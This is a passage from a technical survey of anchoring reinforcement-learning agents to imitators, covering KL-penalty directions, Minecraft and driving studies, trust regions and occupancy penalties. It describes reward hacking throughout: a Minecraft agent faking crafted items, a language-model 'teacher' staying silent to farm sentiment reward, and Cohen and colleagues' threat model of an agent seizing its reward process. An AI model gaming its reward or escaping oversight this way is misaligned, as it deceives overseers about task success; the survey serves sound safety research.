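An imitator also can't guide the use of actions that its demonstrators never had. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* when they replaced Minecraft's crafting menu with 254 one-step crafting actions. They kept the VPT imitator for moving and gathering, and fine-tuned it by training small added layers with about 2% as many parameters as the imitator. For crafting, they bypassed the imitator and called the action that makes the desired item, which worked because each new action had a known purpose.

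### The direction of the KL term

Let τ be the imitator and π the policy in training. An anchor can take three forms:

- KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·ln( π(a)/τ(a) ), the direction of the usual language-model penalty, which averages over the policy's actions;
- KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a)·ln( τ(a)/π(a) ), which averages over the imitator's actions;
- the imitation loss −E[ln π(a|o)], averaged over recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a.

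The imitation loss has the same direction as KL(τ‖π). For any one observation, it equals the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which doesn't depend on π, plus the KL divergence from their distribution to π. In practice, the imitation loss applies only in recorded situations, while a KL term to an imitator can apply in every situation the agent meets.

Baker and colleagues used KL(τ‖π), as did both driving studies described below. This direction preserves skills well but blocks exploits poorly. If the imitator does something useful 1% of the time and the policy has let this fall to one in a million, the penalty is 0.01 nats under KL(π‖τ) and 0.08 under KL(τ‖π), where it grows without limit as the behavior disappears. For a policy that takes an exploit half the time and otherwise copies the imitator, KL(π‖τ) is 2.8 nats if the imitator takes the exploit once in a thousand times and 6.2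 nats if it does so once in a million. KL(τ‖π) is 0.69 nats in both cases.

The optimal policies differ even more. To maximize E[R] − λ·KL(τ‖π), set the derivative for each action equal to a common constant μ, which gives R(a) + λ·τ(a)/π(a) = μ and therefore

π⋆(a) = λ·τ(a) / (μ − R(a)),

where μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier worked example, with a useful action (reward 0.7, reference probability 0.5) and an exploit (reward 1.0, reference probability 0.001), and let all other actions earn nothing. With a coefficient of 0.1, the usual KL penalty gives the exploit a probability of about 4%, and KL(τ‖π) gives it 78%. The figure is still 78% if the imitator takes the exploit once in a billion times.

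So an exploit's rarity under the reference, which makes the usual penalty work, gives almost no protection here. A large enough coefficient still helps, and at λ = 0.5 the exploit's probability is 1.4%. But the coefficient has to exceed about 0.46 in this example, and that threshold depends on how much more reward the exploit earns than everything else, which designers don't know in advance.

### The Minecraft ablation

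Baker and colleagues trained their agent to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for each item along the way, beginning with wooden logs. Even one log requires holding the attack key for 60 consecutive steps, so random keypresses almost never produce one.

The training loss included an anchor term, ρ·KL(τ‖π), in place of an entropy bonus. When the agent has not yet learned which action is better, an entropy bonus pushes it toward random keypresses, while the anchor pushes it toward what a person would probably do in that situation, which is far more likely to lead somewhere new.

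| Starting policy | Regularizer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Entropy bonus | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Imitator | KL to the imitator | Reward of about 13; reached iron ore and furnaces |
| Imitator tuned on early-game videos | KL to the tuned imitator | Reward of 25; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Imitator tuned on early-game videos | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

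The reward function gives at most 4 points for the four items in the last row. That run stopped progressing after 100,000 of the roughly 1.4 million episodes in a full run. The best run made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal.

Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting. The imitator had learned from videos of players smelting iron, but the agent can earn the reward for smelting only after a long chain of earlier steps. Without the anchor, learning to chop wood changes the network and erases the later skills before the agent can earn any reward for them.

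Each row is a single training run. The run without an anchor also used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the normal rate it didn't even learn to collect logs. The lower rate was the best of five tried, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the team suspects that the anchor also prevents destructive early updates, so some of its benefit may come from more stable training rather than from remembering skills.

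### Decay of the anchor

A strong anchor also stops the agent from becoming much better than its demonstrators. Baker and colleagues found that a high ρ prevented the agent from optimizing the reward properly, while a low ρ failed to protect its skills. They therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, which brings it down to roughly 0.027 over about 4,000 iterations. This schedule protects the agent's unrewarded skills early in training and loosens the anchor after the agent has had time to use them.

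The aim was to let the policy eventually maximize the reward, however far that took it from human behavior. This is desirable only if the reward is right. In the worked example, lowering the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.027 raises the probability that the optimal policy uses the exploit from 57% to 94%. As the anchor fades, exploitation depends on whether the agent finds an exploit, whether the exploit earns more reward than other behavior, and when people stop the training. Clipping slows each update but doesn't limit how far the policy moves over the course of training.

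*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of mostly first-hand accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes an exploit of this kind in the Minecraft project. An agent fine-tuned from the general imitator learned to click an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory and the reward function counted it, although the agent had not made it and could not use it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having a table, so it could not go on to make a wooden pickaxe.

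The anchor was probably in use at the time, because Baker and colleagues' published settings include it in every run from a pretrained model except the ablation. But the account does not match their published run from the general imitator, which got as far as iron ore, so it may describe an earlier run or a problem that training later overcame.

Either way, an anchor on individual actions was poorly suited to catching this exploit, because people also open the recipe book, click items and close the inventory. Only the timing and the effect were unusual. The reward was also a hand-written rule that counted items in an inventory. Unlike the reward models that Ackermann and colleagues discuss, such a rule is not derived from samples of the initial policy, so it can be wrong even when the agent behaves much like a person.

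The agent that started from the early-game imitator did not settle on the exploit. The researchers suspect that it already knew how to make a crafting table properly, since nearly all of its extra videos showed players doing so. Once an agent can use real tools to earn the larger rewards that follow, it gets less reward from fake ones. So the better imitator helped by making the legitimate method easy to find, and the later rewards then favored that method over the exploit. This would not work for an exploit that yields more reward than the legitimate method.

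### Reward and human-likeness in driving

Driving studies provide a cleaner test because they measure task success and human-likeness separately. In self-play, where copies of one policy control all the cars, agents can learn to reach their destinations in ways that human drivers would find alarming. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitator on 30 minutes of human driving and minimized

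(1 − λ)·L_PPO + λ·KL(τ‖π),

where L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with clipped updates. At λ = 0.06, the average distance from the paths that human drivers had taken fell from 1.32 to 0.54, while the share of cars that reached their goals fell by only one percentage point. Among replayed human drivers in unfamiliar scenes, collisions fell from 27.3% to 14.65%.

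In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with about 63 years of simulated driving. The agent starts from random weights and earns +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The anchor's coefficient stays at 0.075 throughout training. The results in the table come from tests among replayed human drivers, except for the realism score, which comes from a separate benchmark that compares the agent's behavior with recorded traffic.

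| Measure | No anchor | Anchor from 30 minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goal with no collision, on the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average episode | 3.8 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The imitator alone completed only 37.1% of these drives, so a policy can become competent even if its anchor is not. The demonstrations can also contain mistakes. In the 2024 study, replaying the recorded human actions took the car off the road over 12% of the time because of errors in reconstructing the actions, while the trained agents went off the road 2–4% of the time. However, the 2026 agent's success rate fell to 94.1% when its imitator was trained on only ten minutes of driving. Training the imitator on 30 hours of driving instead of 30 minutes raised the success rate to 97.6% but did not improve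 realism.

Most of this is evidence that an anchor can affect which policy an agent learns among those that earn about the same reward. The anchored agents' longer episodes show that an anchor can also lead agents to give up much of the extra reward for rushing, which nobody wanted them to do. Training discounts future reward by 1% per step, so reaching the goal is worth about 0.68 at the unanchored agent's average pace and 0.53 at the anchored agent's. The anchored agents kept longer following distances and yielded at intersections, and the share of at-fault collisions severe enough to carry a serious risk of injury fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

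The anchor resisted this mild form of exploitation. The incentive was modest, the coefficient did not decay, and driving too fast is visible in every action, unlike the crafting trick. The tests also used replayed and rule-based drivers, not people who could react. Cornelisse and colleagues point to similar work on the board game Diplomacy, where KL terms toward human play produced agents that coordinated better with human partners.

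### Anchors that move

Fixed demonstrations become a burden once the agent is better than the demonstrators. Instead of weakening the anchor, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, replace what it copies. They start with ten demonstrations per task in a buffer. Whenever the robot succeeds in no more steps than the longest demonstration, its own attempt joins the buffer. The loss is

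β_t·L_PPO + L_BC, with β_t = tanh(t/T),

where L_BC is the imitation loss on the buffer, t the training step and T a warm-up period of 40,000 steps. Training begins as pure imitation, because early estimates of future reward are poor, and β_t reaches 0.76 after 40,000 steps and 0.995 after 120,000. The imitation loss keeps its full weight throughout all 500,000 steps.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 93% of the time. Imitation alone reached 70% with ten demonstrations per task and 89% with a hundred. PPO alone averaged 24% and scored zero on five of the tasks. The buffer accounts for only part of the gain, since the method also treats four consecutive movements as one action. On an object-pushing task, removing this grouping cut success from 77% to about 40%. Keeping the buffer fixed left only a marginal gain on that task, and admitting the robot's own attempts without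 restriction lowered success by about 10%.

These results are good evidence that the method helps against unstable training. They don't test reward hacking, because the simulator's success signal was presumably correct. With a faulty signal, the buffer could make reward hacking worse. An exploit that registers as a success in few steps would pass the filter, and the imitation loss would teach the policy to repeat it. A cautious designer would have people inspect new entries, or at least keep the original demonstrations in a separate buffer with its own weight.

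A residual policy leaves the imitator frozen and learns a correction to its output. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, use

a = a_base + a_δ, with every component of a_δ between −ξ and ξ,

where a_base is the frozen robot model's command and a_δ the correction. The policy loss contains no KL or imitation term, so the only restriction is the size of the correction. If ξ was too large, performance dropped early in training because the robot strayed into unproductive behavior. If it was too small, the final result suffered. They recommend 0.5 for one simulated benchmark, LIBERO, and 0.1 for another, SimplerEnv.

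They then trained the original models to copy the successful corrected attempts. Average success rose from 91.8% to 99.2% on three sets of LIBERO tasks with one model, and from 71.8% to 96.6% on four SimplerEnv tasks with another. On a real robot arm, a model trained this way picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 after further training on human demonstrations.

Unlike an average KL budget, the bound holds for every command, but it does not limit where the robot ends up. The commands are small changes in the gripper's position, so a steady correction of 0.1 adds up to ten full-size movements over 100 steps. The last stage also makes the corrected behavior part of the base model, so if engineers repeated the procedure, each new round would start from a base that had already changed.

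### Tests against reward hacking

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that staying near a reference can prevent exploitation. In its experiments, a language model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better against human-written answers with a KL penalty than without one. However, the paper was not about building anchors for new action spaces. Its reference was already a capable language model, and the new actions were still text.

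*Correlated Proxies* (2024) covers four realistic settings, only one of which is language-model training. It defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. Hacking occurs when a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior stops correlating with it under optimization. The paper proves that regularizing toward the base policy can prevent this. In all four settings, a χ² penalty on occupancy (how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there) reduced hacking more than the usual KL penalty on actions.

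For a single decision, the χ² divergence from a base policy b is Σ π(a)²/b(a) − 1. Suppose a policy raises an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred. The usual KL divergence is 0.08 nats, less than the 0.14 nats for doubling an ordinary action's probability from 25% to 50%. The χ² divergence is about 100 for the exploit and 0.33 for the ordinary action. It therefore penalizes changes like the exploit's, which barely affect KL(τ‖π).

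Using occupancy also helps with exploits such as the fake crafting table, where each action is normal but the resulting situation is not. But a designer with only demonstrations would first have to estimate how often people reach each situation, and half an hour of driving contains few rare situations. If a situation never occurs in the recordings, the designer can't tell whether people avoid it or had no occasion to enter it.

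## When an imitation anchor stops constraining the agent

A KL penalty toward an imitator keeps the policy close to the imitator, but the goal is to keep it close to the demonstrators. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can keep the penalty small and still act nothing like the demonstrators, most easily in situations the demonstrators never encountered.

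### Near the imitator, far from the demonstrators

Let μ be the demonstrators' policy and, as before, τ the imitator and π the policy in training. Good imitation makes KL(μ‖τ) small, and the penalty makes KL(π‖τ) small. If KL divergence behaved like distance on a map, π and μ would then have to be close too, but it does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrators never press a certain button, while the imitator presses it 1% of the time and the policy does the same. Then

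- KL(μ‖τ) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats;
- KL(π‖τ) = 0;
- KL(π‖μ) = ∞.

Although the imitator fits the demonstrations almost perfectly, the policy does something the demonstrators would never do and incurs no penalty. With a KL budget of 1 nat, it could press the button 36% of the time.

Even a well-trained imitator can assign the press a 1% probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the probability of unobserved events, gives 1/100 after 98 recorded choices without a press. A learner that assigned zero would often be wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has no relevant recordings, so a careful one has to leave some probability on many actions that the demonstrators would rule out. An optimizer can then look for the most rewarding of those actions and make it common.

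### Little constraint in new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Its candidate explanations of the demonstrators are all computer programs that predict the next action. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as recordings come in. The imitator's prediction τ is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

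Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U the reward that the agent maximizes, and h the history so far. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any target v below the best achievable expected reward, Cohen and colleagues show that some policy π earns more than v and satisfies, from then on,

KL(π‖τ) ≤ Δ·ln 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·τ(h)).

The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term is the number that the search needs in order to recognize a policy that beats v. (The published theorem has Δ divided by log 2, which is a looser bound. The version here follows from the proof.)

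For each program in the mixture, the proof constructs a modified copy that behaves like the original until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns more than v and follows it. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot favor one over the other. When E happens, the modified copies therefore still hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's never exceeds Δ·ln 2.

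The bound has no term for how the demonstrators behaved or how many recordings there were. More recordings help only because more of the simple events will have already occurred in them, and there are always new simple events to come. For example, reaching step 10^100 is an unprecedented event that takes only six characters to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

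The agent also doesn't need to encounter such an event early. KL divergence adds up over time, so a policy can copy the imitator, adding no divergence, until something new happens and then use its whole KL budget.

The bound's size determines how restrictive it is, and nobody knows that size for a realistic task. If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would use up to 69 nats of KL divergence, more than many training runs allow in total. But the agent incurs this divergence only once. Averaged over 10,000 actions, 69 nats is 0.007 nats per action, which would look negligible on a chart of average KL per step. The theorem is therefore a good reason to limit the total divergence over an agent's run instead of the average.

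Several of the theorem's assumptions are far from current practice, including its use of Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute. The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training would find it. The result is also worrying only if near-maximal reward is itself harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure maximal reward forever by taking control of the process that rewards it. They defend assuming Solomonoff induction by describing it as extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. If an anchor fails even with that kind of reasoning, a more careful imitator is unlikely to fix the problem.

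### Why new action spaces are full of such situations

A language model is trained on a large share of everything people have written, so truly new situations in text are fairly rare. Demonstrations in a new action space may cover only half an hour of driving or 25 attempts to open a door. An interface with 20 tools allows 8,000 different sequences of three calls, and a recording of 1,000 consecutive calls contains at most 998 of them, so at least 87% never appear. Most of these sequences are pointless, but each takes only a few bits to describe.

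The agent can often cause a new event by itself, for example by creating a folder with a name nobody has used or calling two tools in an order nobody has tried. The event only has to be new to the imitator's training data, which covers very little when the imitator is trained from scratch on a small set of recordings. The demonstrators' experience therefore limits the anchor, and a bigger network cannot remove that limit.

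### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real system by training a language model to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model used here without any chat training, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference for the teacher's policy. After each reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

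They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a workable coefficient. When the coefficient was low, the agent ignored the penalty after finding a rewarding strategy, and when it was high, the agent never started learning. They then switched to an architecture that enforces a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply, which the classifier rates as neutral, worth 0.5. That score is mediocre, but empty exchanges use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single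 spacing between messages, which fit even more rewards into the episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, and the agent kept the conversation empty only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with 95% margins of error of about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
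|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the episode length without raising the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the teacher sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, because a larger part of each episode came after the switch.

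The paper acknowledges that its experiment does not test the theory directly. In the theorem, the harmful policy is simple because a short program can search for high reward. Silence is simple for a different reason, so the experiment leaves this step untested. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and both it and the training process are too weak for a direct test.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 times, even if the reference is a perfect imitation. Imitation errors were needed for the switch only if the people who wrote Mixtral's training text produce such silent conversations less often than that. Cohen and colleagues find a higher rate implausible, but they didn't measure it, and scraped text could well contain broken transcripts and blank templates. The experiment is good evidence that a moderate KL budget allows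 a permanent switch to a simple, bad behavior, but weaker evidence that imitation errors made the switch possible.

### Overconfident imitators

In unfamiliar situations, the idealized imitator spreads probability over too wide a range of actions, while real networks that output continuous actions often spread it over too narrow a range. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied imitators that output a Gaussian distribution, with a network predicting both the mean μ₀ and the spread σ₀ in each situation. On a simulated hand that opens doors, the predicted spread was appropriately small near the demonstrations but shrank almost to zero away from them. Training rewards the network only for fitting the recorded situations, so nothing keeps the spread reasonable in others.

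This makes the penalty most severe where the imitator knows least. Its gradient with respect to an action a contains the term

(a − μ₀) / σ₀²,

which grows without limit as the spread shrinks. If the policy's action differs from the imitator's mean by 0.1, the term is 10 at a variance of 0.01 and 100 at a variance of 0.001. The policy feels a strong pull toward a mean that, away from the demonstrations, is little better than a guess.

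To isolate the effect of the imitator's variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed its mean at one that achieved 60% of the best performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned slowly or its returns collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow. Collapse here means unstable training, which can happen even with a good reward.

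The obvious fixes did not work well. Setting a minimum variance is not enough, since the trained imitators in the experiments already had one of about 0.01. It stops the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward the imitator's bad guesses. Rewarding the imitator for entropy during training did not prevent its variance from shrinking, and averaging several networks did not fully prevent it. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, reduced the problem without removing it.

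Their remedy is to replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new situation with the recorded ones. For a situation s and recorded situations S, its variance is

σ₀²(s) = k(s,s) − k(s,S)·k(S,S)⁻¹·k(S,s),

where k measures how similar two situations are. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is the part that the demonstrations remove. Far from every recording the second term vanishes, so the variance returns to its starting value.

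On the door task, with 25 demonstrations, the agent trained with the new anchor reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps of interaction. AWAC, a leading earlier method, needed four times as many. In a separate test, the imitators differed only in their variance. Policies anchored with network-based variances never exceeded 20% success and then deteriorated, whereas those anchored with the Gaussian process variance reached nearly 100%. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as 15. The method gets slower with more data. With 1,000 recorded steps, a training epoch took 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it took 47.

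Rudner and colleagues measured task performance under correct rewards, where more freedom to depart from the demonstrations is an advantage. That freedom may not be an advantage when the reward is faulty. If the spread returns to 1 for commands between −1 and 1, a policy with the same spread can move its mean from the middle of the range to either end while adding only 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. The Gaussian process keeps the penalty from enforcing bad guesses by nearly removing the penalty in unfamiliar situations, which is the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe. With a KL penalty toward a single distribution, the designer has to choose between enforcing a guess and constraining the policy very little.

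### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a third option, which is that the agent stops and asks a person. It builds on an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022 and works as follows:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrators by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
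3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Use the probability left over to ask a demonstrator what to do.

Suppose two models remain and there are two actions. In a familiar situation, one model gives the actions 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, 60% and 30%, and asks for help the remaining 10% of the time. In an unfamiliar situation, one model might give them 90% and 10% and the other 10% and 90%. An ordinary Bayesian average would give each action 50%, but the pessimistic imitator gives each 10% and asks for help 80% of the time.

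The guarantee needs the true demonstrator policy μ to be among the candidates. If α is smaller than δ times μ's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the kept set always contains μ. The pessimistic imitator τ_α then never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

KL(π‖τ_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrators, so the agent cannot do anything they would never do. This restores the protection of a trusted reference, but it also has the same limits, because the agent can still amplify an exploit that the demonstrators stumble into once in a thousand times.

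The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophes are possible, they hesitate to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations. Rudner and colleagues' ensemble results support that caution, since networks trained on the same demonstrations can all be confidently wrong in the same places.

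The agent could also need a lot of help. If the shortest program for the demonstrators were 100 bits long and δ were 1%, α would have to be below 10⁻³². An equally complex wrong model that differed from the demonstrators by 0.1 nats per action would then stay in the set for about 740 demonstrated actions. The probability that the imitator requests help does tend to zero, because the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite, so it can exceed 10% on only finitely many steps. That result applies to the imitator acting by itself, and an optimizer that seeks out new situations could plausibly need help for longer.

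Asking for help also works only if someone can show the agent what to do. A person can take over a robot arm or choose a tool call, but no person can demonstrate the right latent vector for a model to pass to itself.

### Penalizing where the agent goes

Changing how the penalty measures distance can make things worse. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions. Even if the reference perfectly copies demonstrators who would never attempt a catastrophe, an agent with a limit of 1% could attempt one 1% of the time. A finite limit on KL divergence from a perfect copy rules that out.

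The χ² penalty on occupancy in *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, is a better candidate. It comes with a bound on true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, over the situations and actions of the base policy. Measure each policy's gain over the base in standard deviations of the relevant reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ),

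where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. The proof is short. With both rewards standardized, the difference between the proxy and r times the true reward has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the average of that difference by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

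Penalties on actions have no such bound. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty from a broad family, including KL and χ² on actions, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized objective while losing true reward. Their construction relies on small changes that accumulate. For example, if a base policy has a 1% chance per step of slipping permanently into a bad state, doubling that chance adds about 0.004 nats of KL divergence per step, but after 50 steps the share of runs in the bad state rises from 39% to 64%. The same pattern appears in their glucose simulator experiments, where a policy gives slightly less insulin each time and blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

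They trained policies on flawed proxies in five settings:

- In traffic, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes.
- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose control, the proxy favored saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In chatbot training, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy for one with 8 billion.
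- In a small gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler from which every tomato plant looked watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Each penalty has its best coefficient.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
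| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did best where effects build up over time. In glucose control it captured 86% of the improvement available from the true reward, while the action penalty captured none. In the pandemic task it captured only 11%, so it avoided harm but made little progress. The best coefficient was also chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

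For a chatbot that gives a single answer, occupancy and action penalties are the same, so the small difference in that row comes from using χ² instead of KL. The difference in reliability was larger. The five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons against the starting model, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one of them hacked the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to diverge once language models use tools or hold long conversations.

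The base policies for traffic, glucose and the pandemic were imitators, trained on data from a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller and a set of lockdown strategies, respectively. The results are therefore directly relevant to imitation anchors. They also show how to estimate occupancy from few demonstrations, by running the imitator and recording which states it visits. This is easy in a simulator, but on a live system someone would first have to agree to let the imitator act.

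An occupancy penalty should discourage an agent from seeking out situations that the imitator rarely reaches. It helps less when a new situation arises on its own, because the imitator reaches it just as often. If such a situation takes up 0.1% of the agent's time and the imitator takes a harmful action in it with 1% probability, a policy that always takes that action in it has a χ² of only about 0.1.

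The bound is also uninformative about actions the base policy never takes. If the agent can improve only by using such an action, for example by calling a new tool, χ² is infinite, as is the KL divergence.

### Planning for the worst reward

Computing an occupancy penalty requires a second network, a discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's visits from the base policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the policy takes a given action in a given situation than the base policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that policies trained with the original method still went to places the base policy never visited. In theory the penalty there is infinite, but the discriminator had received too few updates to detect these visits. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced them. The paper's error bound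 for the estimate shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound requires about 16 times as much data.

They also change the objective. Instead of trusting one proxy, the agent maximizes its return under the worst reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. In standardized units, this worst-case gain is

r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. At χ² = 4 the two bounds are almost equal, so the new objective mainly helps policies that use their divergence efficiently.

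Across the same kinds of environment, the new method had better worst-case returns than the original and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since the method optimizes worst-case return. Liu and colleagues also excluded from that calculation any run that entered regions the reference policy does not cover, and separately reported how often this happened. They detected no such runs in the pandemic and glucose settings, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

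The method still needs a reference policy and a value for the correlation r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r. Their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. The correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be where the reference policy never goes, so a policy optimized for the worst case must avoid every action the demonstrators never tried.

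## Trust regions around the current policy

A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from its current version, whereas the KL penalties and imitation anchors described so far compare the policy with something fixed. Even an output head with random weights has a current version, so engineers can use a trust region from the first update without a trusted reference. Trust regions protect well against unstable training, but they don't limit how far the policy can move over many updates.

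### The improvement bound behind TRPO

After an update, a policy takes different actions and so meets different situations, but the only recordings available come from the policy as it was before. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), worked out how large an update can be before those recordings become misleading. They estimate the gain from a new policy π with

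L(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (π(a)/π_old(a)) · A ],

where the average is over episodes recorded under the old policy π_old, the sum runs over time steps t, A is the advantage of the recorded action, and γ is the discount factor for future reward. The estimate reweights the recorded actions to match the new policy, but it ignores the change in the situations the policy meets. For very small updates that change doesn't matter. For larger ones, the expected total reward J satisfies

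J(π) ≥ J(π_old) + L(π) − C · max KL(π_old‖π), with C = 4Mγ/(1−γ)²,

where M is the largest possible advantage and the maximum is over all situations. At π = π_old, the last two terms are zero. An update that maximizes the right side therefore can't lower the reward, and a series of such updates never makes the policy worse.

The guarantee allows only tiny updates. If γ is 0.99 and M is 1, C is about 39,600, so an update of 0.01 nats is guaranteed to help only if L rises by more than 396. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint in TRPO, which maximizes L(π) while keeping the average KL(π_old‖π) over visited situations below a limit δ. This gives up the strict guarantee, but reward still tended to rise steadily on simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and on Atari games played from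 screen images.

J is the expected value of the reward used in training. If that reward function is wrong, the theorem still guarantees that J improves steadily, even when the policy improves it by exploiting the reward function's errors.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the improvement bound holds for either direction of KL divergence. However, the direction matters a great deal for rare actions. With a limit of 0.01 nats on KL(π_old‖π), the direction TRPO uses, a single update can raise an exploit's probability from one in a million to 1%. With the same limit on KL(π‖π_old), which the 2026 paper uses, the update can raise it to at most about 0.16%.

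### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

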